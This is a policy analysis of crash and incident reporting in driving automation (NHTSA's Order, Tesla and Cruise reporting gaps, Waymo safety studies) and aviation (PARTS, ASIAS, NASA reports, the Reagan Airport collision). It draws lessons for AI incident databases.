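A carmaker that expects the public to rank it by its crash reports has an incentive to search less thoroughly for crashes. AI developers would face the same problem in a shared pool of incident data if one reviewed nearly all of its agents' runs while another checked only a small sample. The developer that found more failures would seem to have the less reliable system.

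Analysts can correct the bias with an independent list of crashes. In the example, insurers have records of 50 of each carmaker's crashes. NHTSA's files contain 45 of the 50 on the insurers' list for A and 15 of the 50 for B, which suggests that A reports 90% of its crashes and B reports 30%. Dividing each company's number of reports by its estimated reporting rate gives 100 crashes for each (90 ÷ 0.9 and 30 ÷ 0.3). Statisticians call this method capture–recapture. Police records could be used instead of insurance claims.

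The method works only if the company is no more likely to learn of crashes on the insurers' list than of other crashes. In practice it probably is, since an owner who files an insurance claim may well complain to the carmaker too. Suppose B still reports 30 crashes, but 25 of them are among the insurers' 50. The analyst would then estimate that B detects half its crashes and had 60 in all. The correction would remove much of the false difference between A and B, but not all of it.

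Small samples make the corrected total uncertain. Finding 15 crashes out of 50 is consistent with a true detection rate of about 19% to 44%, so B's corrected total could be about 70 to 160. The analyst also has to know whether the system was on in each crash, which police and insurers often can't tell. Matching the lists is easiest with full vehicle identification numbers, which the public files do not include, so the agency is better placed to do this work than outside researchers are.

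If Tesla detected 90% of its Level 2 crashes and the other carmakers detected 30% of theirs, Tesla's 85% share of reported crashes would correspond to about 65% of all crashes. Nobody has published the true detection rates, so this calculation shows only how far the reported share could be from the true one.

### Tesla's late reports

The Order's deadline runs from the day a company hears of a crash, so a report can arrive weeks after the crash without breaking the rules, as Ford's did. But in August 2025, Claims Journal (2025) reported that NHTSA was looking into Tesla reports that had arrived "several months or more" after the crashes. NHTSA said the delays came from a problem with Tesla's data collection, which Tesla said it had fixed.

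NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla dated September 25, lists 123 reports with potentially concerning delays, equivalent to about 5% of the Level 2 reports Tesla had filed by the end of the year. Many of the 123 have consecutive numbers, which suggests Tesla filed them in batches. For each report, NHTSA asked when Tesla first had notice of the crash, since that determines whether Tesla missed a deadline.

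More seriously, NHTSA also said in the letter that it had received information alleging that customers had told Tesla of crashes with Autopilot or Full Self-Driving engaged, and that Tesla may not have reported them. The agency asked for a list of any such crashes. If the allegation is right, even a company with extensive telematics can fail to report crashes its customers told it about.

Late reports also distort trends. The most recent months in the files tend to look safer than they were, because some of their crashes have not yet been reported. A researcher who downloaded the data before one of Tesla's batches arrived would have got different counts for the same months than one who downloaded it afterward.

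### What Cruise left out

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but ran over her before stopping. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise filed its first report the next day, but neither its written account nor the follow-up report of October 11 mentioned the dragging. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the agency's September 2024 settlement with Cruise, the company first described the dragging in an updated report on November 3, a month after the crash.

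Cruise gave NHTSA a video showing the dragging, so the agency did not depend on the written report. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise employees tried to play the video for NHTSA on the morning of October 3, but technical difficulties kept the part with the dragging from playing. They sent a copy later that day but did not correct the report. Anyone with only the written report would have learned that a robotaxi had hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, but not that the robotaxi had then dragged the person. Engineers at a rival company might have seen little to learn from that report. If they had known that the car drove off with a person underneath it, they would have had something to test for at once.

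Besides the $1.5 million civil penalty, Cruise accepted a $500,000 criminal fine in a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, which lets prosecutors resume the prosecution if the company breaks the terms. Cruise also admitted in the agreement that it provided a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation.

Cruise also reviewed all its earlier reports and added necessary details to four, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. The October report was therefore not the only incomplete one, but a company's review of its own reports is weak evidence of how many others there were. NHTSA does not routinely verify reports, and most crashes draw far less attention than the October crash did.

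The investigation also gives a rare indication of how much the Order leaves out. When NHTSA closed its defect inquiry into Cruise, after a recall and the end of the company's operations, it noted that Cruise had found 1,113 reports involving a conflict with a pedestrian. Only five were collisions, three of which caused injuries. Because the Order excludes near misses, almost all of these conflicts would have gone unreported even if Cruise had filed every report the Order required.

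### Duplicates and misclassified systems

Before the 2025 amendment, the developer of a driving system and the operator of the vehicle might both report the same crash, and each could file several versions of its report. Anyone who counts the rows in the older files will therefore count some crashes more than once.

NHTSA gives related reports a shared incident number, but the number may be missing or wrong if a company entered the vehicle's details incorrectly. Researchers have had to remove duplicates themselves. *Exploratory analysis of injury severity under different levels of driving automation* (2023), which used 1,001 Level 2 records from NHTSA, compared the times and places of crashes to find entries that might describe the same event.

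Even when a company has few reports, its total can vary with the counting method. The NTSB found 35 Ford reports in NHTSA's data files, while a chart on NHTSA's website showed 31. The NTSB thought NHTSA had probably decided that some of the crashes did not need reporting. One of the 35 involved a car that Ford was testing but another manufacturer had built, so a count by reporting company would include a competitor's car in Ford's total.

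The totals for Tesla vary too. Lambert counted nearly 4,000 Tesla crashes by September 2026, while the NTSB counted 2,439 through December 2025. New crashes could account for much of the difference, but Lambert and the NTSB may also have counted repeated reports differently.

NHTSA acknowledges that companies have also sometimes labelled Level 2 systems as ADS, and ADS as Level 2, and says it is working with them to correct the records. These errors make a human-supervised system look driverless, or a driverless one look supervised, and put the crash in a group with a different reporting threshold.

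NHTSA's charts now rely on a field that records which type of system was engaged. They leave out reports in which the company answered "Unknown, see Narrative". That answer refers the reader to the free-text account of the crash, which the company may have asked NHTSA to withhold.

### Withheld narratives

A company can ask NHTSA to keep three answers in a crash report confidential. Lambert found that Tesla withholds all three on virtually all of its Level 2 reports, including 99.9% of the narratives. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none of theirs. Because Tesla files about 85% of Level 2 reports, about the same share of the narratives is missing from the public files.

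The other carmakers disclose their crash narratives, which suggests that a narrative need not reveal valuable secrets. Tesla might reply that it has more to lose, since it has far more crashes for competitors and opposing lawyers to study. But the number of crashes also makes Tesla's narratives the most useful to everyone else.

Lambert has tried to recover some of the missing information by matching the public reports to press coverage of fatal crashes. The reports still give the city, month, time of day, vehicle, type of road and speed before the crash. When these details match a news story, Lambert can often link the report to a specific crash that the press had covered as an ordinary accident.

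The matching shows that driver assistance was in use in particular crashes, but not how many crashes Tesla failed to report. To estimate that, an investigator would have to start with an independent list of crashes and look for each one in NHTSA's files, as in the insurance example.

Competing developers probably lose more from the missing narratives than from the missing mileage. An engineer looking for faults to test needs to know what the system did before the crash, but often does not need to know how common such crashes are.

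### No mileage, and a change of rules in 2025

The Order collects no exposure data. The older files have a "Mileage" column, but it gives the distance the crashed vehicle had covered, not the total for the company's vehicles.

Raw incident counts are hard to interpret without the number of miles driven. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compares autonomous-vehicle incidents from a public AI incident database with the 23.4 million autonomous miles that companies reported driving in California between December 2020 and November 2024. The monthly count of incidents rose very slightly, while the number per million miles fell. Neither trend was statistically significant, and the two datasets did not match exactly because some of the incidents happened outside California, so the comparison does not prove that the vehicles became safer.

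NHTSA narrowed the reporting rules in June 2025, which also makes it harder to compare crash totals over time. Suppose a carmaker has 100 reportable Level 2 crashes a year under the old rules, and 20 of them are reportable only because a vehicle needed towing. Under the new rules, towing alone no longer triggers a report, so the carmaker would report 80. Its total for 2025 would be about 89, because the change came partway through the year. The annual totals would fall from 100 to 89 to 80 and look like steady progress, even though the cars crashed just as often.

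The new $1,000 damage threshold, which applies when another vehicle hits a robotaxi, distorts the data in a different way. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation points out that a small bump can easily cost more than that on a vehicle fitted with sensors. If two companies' robotaxis were hit in the same way, the company with the more expensive bumper could have to report the crash while the other would not.

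Analysts can avoid most of these problems by comparing only crashes that both sets of rules cover, such as those that killed someone, sent someone to the hospital or set off an air bag. Crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists need more care, because the amendment narrowed that category too. Limiting the comparison leaves fewer crashes to study and doesn't correct for missing mileage or uneven detection.

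### What researchers can learn from the data

Waymo's researchers have produced the best-known comparisons with human drivers by combining the company's crash reports with its own mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two of them. Kusano and colleagues (2024) studied 7.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver, and found that the rate of crashes with any reported injury was 80% lower than a human benchmark and the rate of police-reported crashes was 55% lower. Kusano and colleagues (2025) extended the work to 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections.

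The results depend on mileage that Waymo supplies, but moderate errors would not overturn them. For an equal crash rate to look like a 55% reduction, Waymo would have to overstate its mileage by a factor of about 2.2 or fail to report more than half of its comparable crashes. Either seems unlikely for a company that tracks every car.

The human benchmark is harder to verify, because people often settle minor collisions without calling the police, while a robotaxi company has to report many of its own. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) notes that most benchmarks suffer from this underreporting and from inconsistent definitions of a crash. In the 7.1-million-mile study, Kusano and colleagues corrected for underreporting and for differences in vehicles and roads.

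Correcting for unreported human crashes can change the result substantially. Suppose police records show 4 human crashes per million miles, and robotaxis have 2 crashes of the same kind over that distance. The robotaxis' rate is 50% lower. If the police hear of only two-thirds of human crashes, the true human rate is 6, and the robotaxis' rate is 67% lower. An analyst who overestimates the number of unreported human crashes will make robotaxis look safer than they are. Comparisons of crashes that cause serious injuries are less sensitive to this error, because people are much more likely to report those crashes.

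The Waymo studies provide good evidence that its cars had fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark on the roads where they drove. They don't cover Level 2 systems or other companies' robotaxis, and they are too small to compare death rates. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each road death, so human drivers would average less than one fatal crash in the 56.7 million miles studied.

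Insurance claims provide a check that does not rely on reports under the Order. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Adjusted for distance, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the general driving population. The reductions were 86% and 90% compared with newer cars with modern driver assistance. Liability claims cover only crashes for which somebody seeks to hold the vehicle's side responsible, so they can't show how often other drivers hit Waymo's cars. But the claims data agree with the crash studies, which makes it less likely that gaps in Waymo's reports explain its results.

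Walford reports that an independent analysis by the Sam Schwartz Transportation Research Program at Hunter College reached a much less favourable conclusion. It found that Waymo's nationwide rate of crashes causing death or serious injury was 1.5 times that of New York City's for-hire drivers, and that its rate in the San Francisco Bay Area was more than three times theirs.

This does not directly contradict the Waymo studies, which used a different human benchmark and also counted less serious injuries. For-hire drivers are a sensible comparison for robotaxis because both carry paying passengers. But New York's traffic is slow and dense, and low-speed crashes are less likely to cause serious injury. Crashes this serious are also rare, so a few more or fewer can change the rate noticeably. A comparison with for-hire drivers in the cities where Waymo operates would be fairer.

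Some researchers work around the missing mileage by studying what kinds of crashes occur instead of how often they occur. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types for driverless vehicles and human drivers between 2021 and 2024, and allows for uncertainty about which crashes would have reached the police. If a robotaxi's total crash rate fell by half and its intersection crash rate fell by 80%, intersection crashes would drop from, say, 30% of its total to 12%. The mix can therefore show where a system does relatively well or badly, but not whether it is safe overall, because a company with ten times as many crashes could have the same mix.

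The study also uses quasi-induced exposure, a method that treats the vehicles not at fault in crashes as a rough sample of the traffic on the road. This lets researchers estimate exposure indirectly when they lack mileage data. The method becomes unreliable if a robotaxi's driving style, such as sudden braking, makes other drivers more likely to hit it.

*Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) merged 2,703 rows of NHTSA's data from 2021 to July 2024, then used software to group similar crashes and find conditions that tended to occur together. Such patterns can suggest what to investigate but describe only the reported crashes. If one company files most of the Level 2 reports, a pattern may reflect where its customers drive or which crashes its telematics system detects.

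### NHTSA's defence of the data

NHTSA acknowledges most of these limitations. It warns readers not to assume that the reports are statistically representative of all crashes, and it defends the lack of mileage data by saying that the Order is meant to find defects, not to compare companies. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) similarly argues that the reports are valuable for monitoring incidents but can't support claims about comparative safety without further work.

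This is a good answer to people who rank carmakers by crash counts. It also weakens the Alliance's complaint that the data do not meet the standards for valid statistical comparison, because a regulator can notice a dangerous pattern without calculating a rate. Four reports were enough to prompt the investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, without any figure for the miles Tesla's customers had driven in fog.

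NHTSA's answer does not deal with missing reports, though, because they also make defects harder to find. Suppose that a fault causes six crashes, and officials will notice a pattern once they have four reports. If the company has a 90% chance of detecting each crash, there is a 98% chance that at least four reports will reach NHTSA. If its chance of detecting each crash is 30%, that falls to 7%. A carmaker that knows less about its crashes is therefore less likely to face an investigation. The NTSB made the same general point when it warned that NHTSA can't fully monitor Level 2 systems with an incomplete database.

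Mileage would also help NHTSA itself. For example, officials could see whether a kind of crash became rarer per mile after a company changed its software to fix the fault behind it. NHTSA evidently saw some value in such figures, because its settlement with Cruise required the company to report its mileage every 90 days, broken down by zip code and by whether a human safety driver was on board. Robotaxi operators already have this information, and NHTSA could ask all of them for it without changing the crash form. Many Level 2 manufacturers would first need better telematics, which would also help them find the crashes they now miss.

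## Voluntary data pools among carmakers and airlines

Nine carmakers have given mileage records for 8.6 million vehicles to the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), a data pool that NHTSA and a group of carmakers set up in 2018. NHTSA declined to require this kind of data under the Order. PARTS's founders copied the idea from US aviation, where airlines and their regulator have pooled flight data since 2007. No law requires companies to join either pool. In both, a nonprofit called MITRE holds and analyses the data.

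### Who sees what in PARTS

Each carmaker sends MITRE the identification number and factory-installed safety features of every vehicle in a study. MITRE looks for the same numbers in police crash reports, most of which come through NHTSA. It can then tell whether a car that rear-ended another had automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when it detects a likely collision.

PARTS combines vehicle data from carmakers with crash reports from police, so it can include a crash that the carmaker never detected or reported. This avoids the main weakness of the Level 2 crash files, in which a carmaker that detects fewer of its crashes looks safer. Police miss many minor collisions, but which ones they miss does not depend on how closely a carmaker monitors its cars.

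According to NHTSA's page about the pool, *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*, MITRE gives the carmakers combined, anonymous results, and each can compare its own vehicles with them. The public gets the published studies. NHTSA co-chairs the governing board but has one vote, the same as each carmaker, and the board acts only when everyone agrees, so a single carmaker can block a study it expects to be embarrassing.

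To protect the companies' identities, PARTS includes a class of vehicle, such as small SUVs, only if at least three carmakers have models in it. With only two, each could subtract its own figures from the total to get its rival's, but with three, subtraction gives only the combined figures of the other two. In the mileage study, MITRE also replaced the vehicle identification numbers with codes. These protections make the results less detailed. In one analysis, PARTS had to combine model years into broader groups, partly to satisfy its de-identification rules, and its published results don't show which carmaker's brakes work worst.

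The thirteen carmakers that have contributed data account for about 90% of new US vehicle sales. They include Tesla, which withholds nearly all its crash narratives under the Order, though it was not among the nine that supplied data for the studies published in 2025. Participation is far higher than the railroads' reporting system achieved. But joining PARTS places little burden on a carmaker, because the Department of Transportation pays for the whole programme and a list of which cars have automatic braking is not very sensitive. PARTS is good evidence that rivals will pool data when the burden is small, but much weaker evidence that they would volunteer detailed accounts of their own failures.

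### What the pool found about automatic braking

PARTS has the largest published dataset on how well these features work. Its *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (November 2025) used records of 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023 and 21.2 million police-reported crashes in 16 states. MITRE matched 7.7 million vehicles in those crashes to the carmakers' records, and 2.1 million of them were in the types of crash being studied.

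The table gives the estimated reduction in crashes for vehicles with each feature, compared with vehicles without it. The estimates for automatic braking cover rear-end crashes, those for pedestrian braking cover frontal crashes with people outside vehicles, and those for the lane features cover crashes in which a single vehicle leaves the road.

| Feature | All crashes | Moderate or worse injury | Serious or fatal injury |
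|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | 49.1% | 55.3% | 41.8% |
| Pedestrian automatic braking | 8.5% (injury crashes only) | 7.9% | 10.0% |
| Lane departure warning alone | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Warning plus lane keeping | 5.3% | 9.2% | No clear effect |
| Warning, lane keeping and lane centring | 4.4% | 10.6% | 12% |

The estimate is more precise for all rear-end crashes (95% confidence interval 48.5% to 49.7%) than for serious and fatal ones (36.2% to 46.9%). PARTS suggests that automatic braking helps less in the worst crashes because they often involve high speeds or impaired drivers, which the systems are not designed to handle.

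Braking systems have also improved. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) found that they reduced rear-end crashes by 46% in vehicles from model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52% in those from 2021 to 2023. The data pool probably caused little of this improvement, because PARTS completed its first study of effectiveness only in 2022, when carmakers had already designed most of the newer vehicles.

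### How exposure data made the estimates possible

PARTS usually adjusts for differences in how much people drive vehicles with and without automatic braking by using quasi-induced exposure, an indirect method that researchers have also used for robotaxis. PARTS counts how often other drivers hit each group of vehicles from behind. Automatic braking should have little effect on those crashes, so their number roughly measures how much each group was driven.

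To check the method, PARTS collected actual mileage for *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025), using odometer readings that carmakers had received from dealers or directly from the vehicles. Each carmaker supplied readings for one small SUV and one pickup. The first three rows below are PARTS's figures, and the last two follow from them.

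| | With automatic braking | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 66.8 billion | 23.7 billion |
| Crashes in which the vehicle hit the one in front | 6,104 | 5,213 |
| Crashes in which another vehicle hit it from behind | 25,925 | 10,502 |
| Front-end hits per 100 million miles | 9.1 | 22.0 |
| Front-end hits per 100 hits from behind | 23.5 | 49.6 |

The vehicles with automatic braking hit the car in front 58% less often per mile, although they had more of these crashes in total. The indirect method gives a 53% reduction. Both figures are too high, because vehicles with automatic braking tend to be newer, and newer vehicles crash less for other reasons too. After PARTS adjusted for model year, state, calendar year and whether the vehicle belonged to a fleet, the mileage method gave a 50% reduction and the indirect method 48%.

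The two estimates agree closely, but both use the same crashes, so an error in the police records would affect both. After the adjustments, vehicles with automatic braking were also about 6% less likely per mile to be hit from behind, so the indirect method may slightly underestimate the benefit.

The readings did not have to be frequent. When PARTS estimated a vehicle's mileage on a given date from readings before and after it, the error was generally below 500 miles, even with a gap of two years. A yearly figure for each vehicle would be enough for many safety studies and would not reveal where anyone drove. AI developers could probably provide similar figures, such as the number of agent runs each month, without sharing their logs.

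### What PARTS leaves out

PARTS records which features a car has but not whether they were on. A car with lane centring counts as equipped even if its driver had switched the feature off, which may partly explain why the lane features seem to have so little effect. The data in the 2025 studies also did not cover automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis. The pool has no near misses because it starts from police reports.

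PARTS shares only averages, which is its biggest limitation for anyone hoping to learn from a rival's mistakes. A carmaker can find out that its brakes perform worse than the industry average, but not that a competitor's car misidentified a shadow as a truck or what the competitor did about it.

A newer PARTS study, *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (August 2026), comes closer to identifying what engineers should fix. PARTS looked for conditions in which vehicles with these systems made up an unusually large share of the vehicles that crashed. For example, if automatic braking prevents fewer crashes on ice than on dry roads, cars that have it will make up a larger share of the cars that crash on ice. Among 495,253 rear-end crashes, PARTS found this pattern for older drivers, curved roads and wintry surfaces. For pedestrian braking, PARTS found it in crashes involving people outside the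 vehicle aged 15 to 19, though from only 7,447 crashes.

These are associations and could have other causes. Older drivers may be more likely to buy cars with the feature, for instance, though PARTS used control crashes to allow for such differences. The study also came out almost three years after the last crashes in its data, which happened in September 2023. That delay is tolerable for cars, which stay on the road for many years, but an AI developer may have replaced a model several times by then.

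### How pilots report their own mistakes

Besides pooling flight data, aviation has a system for sharing reports of individual mistakes. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn TWA's.

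The following year, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, created the Aviation Safety Reporting System. It soon handed the system to NASA because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and anyone else in aviation can send NASA an account of something that went wrong. The reporter's name and contact details go on a separate strip of the form. NASA's analysts read the account, phone the reporter if they need to know more, and warn the FAA or others if the hazard seems urgent. They then remove identifying details and send the strip back with a date stamp, keeping no copy. The anonymous account can go into a public database.

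The strip helps the reporter if the FAA learns of the mistake another way. The FAA can still record a violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the reporter's licence if the report went in within ten days. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the reporter must not have committed another in the previous five years. The waiver does not cover accidents, crimes or a lack of competence. The ten days normally run from the mistake, so a pilot has to decide whether to report before knowing whether anyone else noticed, and reporting is usually safer.

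Other companies learn the lessons in several ways. NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report on a crash described below, lists bulletins to the relevant authorities, monthly safety teleconferences, studies on request, and newsletters that the industry uses for training. An airline's competitors can therefore learn what happened without learning which airline was involved.

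The system cannot show how common a problem is because people choose whether to report. A pilot who fears a penalty has more reason to report than one who merely saw something odd.

### ASIAS, the airlines' shared flight data

Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), the programme on which PARTS is modelled, also uses data that are recorded whether or not anyone files a report. Airlines routinely download data from their aircraft's flight recorders and search them for signs of trouble, such as unstable approaches or collision warnings. ASIAS combines these records from many airlines with FAA radar data and reports that pilots and controllers file through separate voluntary programmes.

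A participating airline can ask for combined flight-recorder data to see whether a problem on its own flights is common elsewhere. Outsiders get much less. For the investigation of the 2025 crash, ASIAS provided only general, de-identified summaries of the voluntary reports. The NTSB can see ASIAS's combined data on how close aircraft come to each other only under an agreement with the programme's board.

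### Did reporting make flying safer?

There is little evidence linking either system to fewer accidents, although NHTSA calls ASIAS a "successful model". The FAA says the risk of death on US commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. It credits a joint government-industry safety team, along with new aircraft, new regulations and other activities. ASIAS began only in 2007, so it can explain very little of that fall.

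Many other safety improvements were made while the NASA system was running. From the mid-1970s, just as the system was starting, US airliners had to carry equipment that warns of approaching ground, and from the early 1990s they also had to carry equipment that warns of other aircraft. Engines, simulators and crew training also improved. Every US airline had access to NASA's reports, so researchers cannot compare them with similar airlines that lacked access.

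Reporting may well have contributed to some of these changes, because regulators and manufacturers need to know about a hazard before they can deal with it. The effect is easier to see for a single hazard, as when pilots report a confusing chart and the FAA redraws it. Even then, nobody can count the accidents the clearer chart prevented. The long fall in accident rates is consistent with reporting being valuable, but it doesn't show how valuable reporting was.

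### The collision near Reagan Airport

On the evening of January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet operating as American Airlines flight 5342 collided about half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard both aircraft. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* quotes the agency's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, as saying the conditions for the tragedy "were in place long before the night of Jan. 29."

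The helicopter was flying down the Potomac on Route 4, a published helicopter route that passes beneath the approach to runway 33. The jet's crew had expected to land on runway 1 but agreed to use runway 33 when the controller asked. Homendy (2026) told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that one controller was handling both planes and helicopters, 12 aircraft in all about 90 seconds before the crash. The helicopter's instructor pilot twice said that the crew could see the jet and asked to keep clear of it by eye, and the controller agreed both times. The controller also told the crew to pass behind the jet, but they did not hear those words because someone in the helicopter had pressed a microphone key at that moment.

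The jet's collision-avoidance system warned its pilots of nearby traffic about 20 seconds before impact. It didn't tell them to climb or descend, because its designers had switched off those instructions below 900 feet during descent to avoid nuisance alerts. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

Investigators then went through the existing safety data and found years of close encounters between planes and helicopters near the airport.

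| Source | Period | Encounters near the airport | Who had access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots' voluntary reports through their airlines | Feb 2020 – Oct 2024 | 85 | Airlines and ASIAS |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | Jan 2011 – Aug 2023 | 26 | FAA and ASIAS |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | Mar 2013 – Mar 2024 | 90 | FAA and ASIAS |
| Reports to NASA | 1988 – 2024 | 33 | Anyone |
| Army near-miss reports | Oct 2019 – Feb 2025 | 0 | Army |
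| Flight recorders: instructions to climb or descend because of a helicopter | 2021 – 2024 | 78 | Airlines and ASIAS |
| Radar: within 1 nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically | Oct 2021 – Dec 2024 | 15,214 | Mainly FAA and ASIAS |

Some of the reports closely resembled the crash. One pilot landing on runway 33 had told NASA that a helicopter crew confirmed seeing the plane and then seemed to turn straight into its path. Another had swerved to avoid a helicopter about 400 feet above the ground. Controllers had described how hard it was to handle planes and helicopters at the same time.

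The radar count averages 390 encounters a month, while pilots filed about 1.5 reports a month, which suggests that they reported almost none of the encounters. But many of the encounters may have been routine, with the helicopter crew watching the plane and keeping clear. Counting only encounters in which the aircraft came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically reduces the radar total to 85, or about 2.2 a month. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026), a presentation to the NTSB's board, noted that early and later estimates had conflicted and that there was no standard definition of a close encounter.

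The danger may also have been hard to pick out beforehand. The 90 relevant mandatory reports were among 172,518 that controllers had filed about the airport's airspace. Collision-avoidance systems told pilots to climb or descend less often near Reagan than in the country as a whole, at 13.9 instructions per 10,000 flights against 21.7. An analyst comparing airports by that rate would have found 113 with more reason for concern. But the system could not issue those instructions to a descending plane below 900 feet, so the rate missed the most dangerous encounters, those in the last part of the approach, where this collision happened. Adjusting for the number of flights could not correct that omission.

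The FAA could have learned of the problem without a clever analysis, though, because a working group had proposed ways to make Route 4 safer. The FAA had not adopted them. Price also found that the FAA's rules for its own air traffic organisation did not call for sharing information about hazards with outsiders, although the FAA required this of the companies it regulates. Staff feared retaliation for raising safety concerns. The radar system that measured how close planes came to helicopters on the route was used mainly to study efficiency, and nobody routinely compiled its figures on close encounters.

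The Army knew even less. The Defense Department required a programme to monitor flight data for safety but had not funded it, so the Army did not monitor data from its helicopters. FAA data show that 260 of 523 helicopter flights on the northern stretch of Route 4 exceeded the altitude limit at least once. Helicopter operators also didn't know that their aircraft had been setting off alarms in airliners, because the warnings appeared only in the airliners' cockpits.

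In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB therefore faults the FAA first, for placing the route so close to a runway approach, for not regularly reviewing its helicopter routes and the available data, and for not acting on recommendations to reduce the risk. Six weeks after the crash, the NTSB published the radar count and called for urgent restrictions on the route. Within days, the FAA closed the stretch beside the airport, persuaded by data that had existed for years.

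Better sharing would have helped the Army and the airlines' pilots, some of whom had never heard of the helicopter routes. But the FAA already had most of the evidence, and it had the power to move the route. A law requiring more reports would not have solved the problem unless it also required someone to review them and respond.

### What would carry over to AI

AI developers could copy many features of aviation's data pools, including a neutral operator, the removal of names and protection for people who report promptly. The conditions that help those pools work would be harder to reproduce.

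Airlines buy most of their large aircraft from two manufacturers, Boeing and Airbus, so when one airline discovers a faulty part or confusing display, the finding often applies directly to its competitors' aircraft. AI developers build their own models, so a developer that receives a report has to test whether its own model fails in the same way.

The people who would report AI incidents also differ from pilots and controllers. Pilots and controllers train for years and follow standard procedures, so they can usually recognise a departure from them, whereas a user who sees a chatbot or agent misbehave may not realise that anything is wrong. Pilots and controllers also value a waiver of penalties because it protects their personal licences, which AI engineers don't have. For AI, automatic searches of agents' logs might be a better starting point than voluntary reports, as when airlines search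 their flight recorders. The Army's experience suggests that developers would also need to hear from others, since an agent can cause trouble on another company's systems without leaving a sign in its developer's records.

PARTS can hide one carmaker among several, but anonymity would be difficult for AI developers because only a handful train the most capable models. Requiring at least three contributors to each result would prevent many detailed comparisons, and engineers might recognise a rival's product from the description of an incident.

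Aviation also has the NTSB, which can investigate a crash without having to defend the rules or the airspace involved. It assembled the evidence about Route 4 from records that the FAA, the Army, NASA and the airlines had kept apart, and it publicly blamed the FAA. No comparable body investigates failures of general-purpose AI. Even the NTSB did this only after 67 people had died, so an AI pool would need someone with the authority to act on near misses before a disaster.

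## How the public AI incident databases are designed

AI has no equivalent of the NTSB, but several organisations keep lists of AI failures. The best known are the AI Incident Database (AIID), the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. All three are public and rely mainly on press reports. MITRE, the nonprofit that holds the pooled data of US carmakers and airlines, runs a fourth scheme, to which organisations report incidents confidentially.

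The three public databases are independent of AI developers. A single carmaker can block a PARTS study, but an AI company can't keep an embarrassing failure out of the AIID once a newspaper has reported it. The databases also cover harm to people who would not be represented in a pool of developers, such as victims of deepfake scams. They mostly lack the technical detail that would let an engineer look for the same fault in another system.

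### Four ways to collect incidents

In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) recalls starting work on the AI Incident Database (AIID) in late 2018 because companies were repeating the same mistakes and had no shared record of what had gone wrong. The first entries came largely from Google searches. According to the database's own history, a research assistant searched for keywords taken from an existing set of links and opened anything promising in the first three pages of results. Anyone can now submit a report, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident, adds to an existing one or falls outside the database's scope.

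AIAAIC stands for "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies". It began in June 2019 as a private project to understand the reputational risks of AI, according to OECD's *AIAAIC Repository*, an entry in a catalogue of AI tools. Because it covers controversies as well as incidents, it can include a public dispute over a surveillance system even if nobody can identify a specific event that caused harm.

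The OECD's monitor, which opened in 2023, depends much less on human editors. Software scans news articles, selects those that seem to describe AI incidents or hazards, and groups articles about the same event. MITRE launched AI Incident Sharing in 2024, building on ATLAS, its public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. Participants can receive anonymised data about one another's incidents, so this scheme comes closest to pooling, although it is voluntary and mainly concerns security.

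| | AIID | AIAAIC | OECD monitor | MITRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of entries | Public reports, mostly from the press | Public reports, mostly from the press | News articles that software finds | Confidential reports from organisations |
| What qualifies | A specific event in which AI contributed to harm or near harm | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms or automation | Harm that happened, or an event that could plausibly lead to it | Attacks on AI systems and failures of them |
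| Who edits | AIID editors | AIAAIC's own contributors | Mostly software | MITRE |
| Main fields | Date, description, developer, deployer, harmed parties, systems | Date, country, sector, operator, technology, impacts | Date, country, industry, people affected, type of harm | The system, what happened to it and the effects |
| Classification | Several schemes from outside groups | Its own categories | OECD categories | ATLAS attack techniques |
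| Access | Free to read and download | Free, with some impact data for premium members | Free to read | Participants only |
| Size | More than 1,200 incidents in November 2025 | More than 1,000 entries, by an older count | Thousands of incidents and hazards | Outsiders can't count them |

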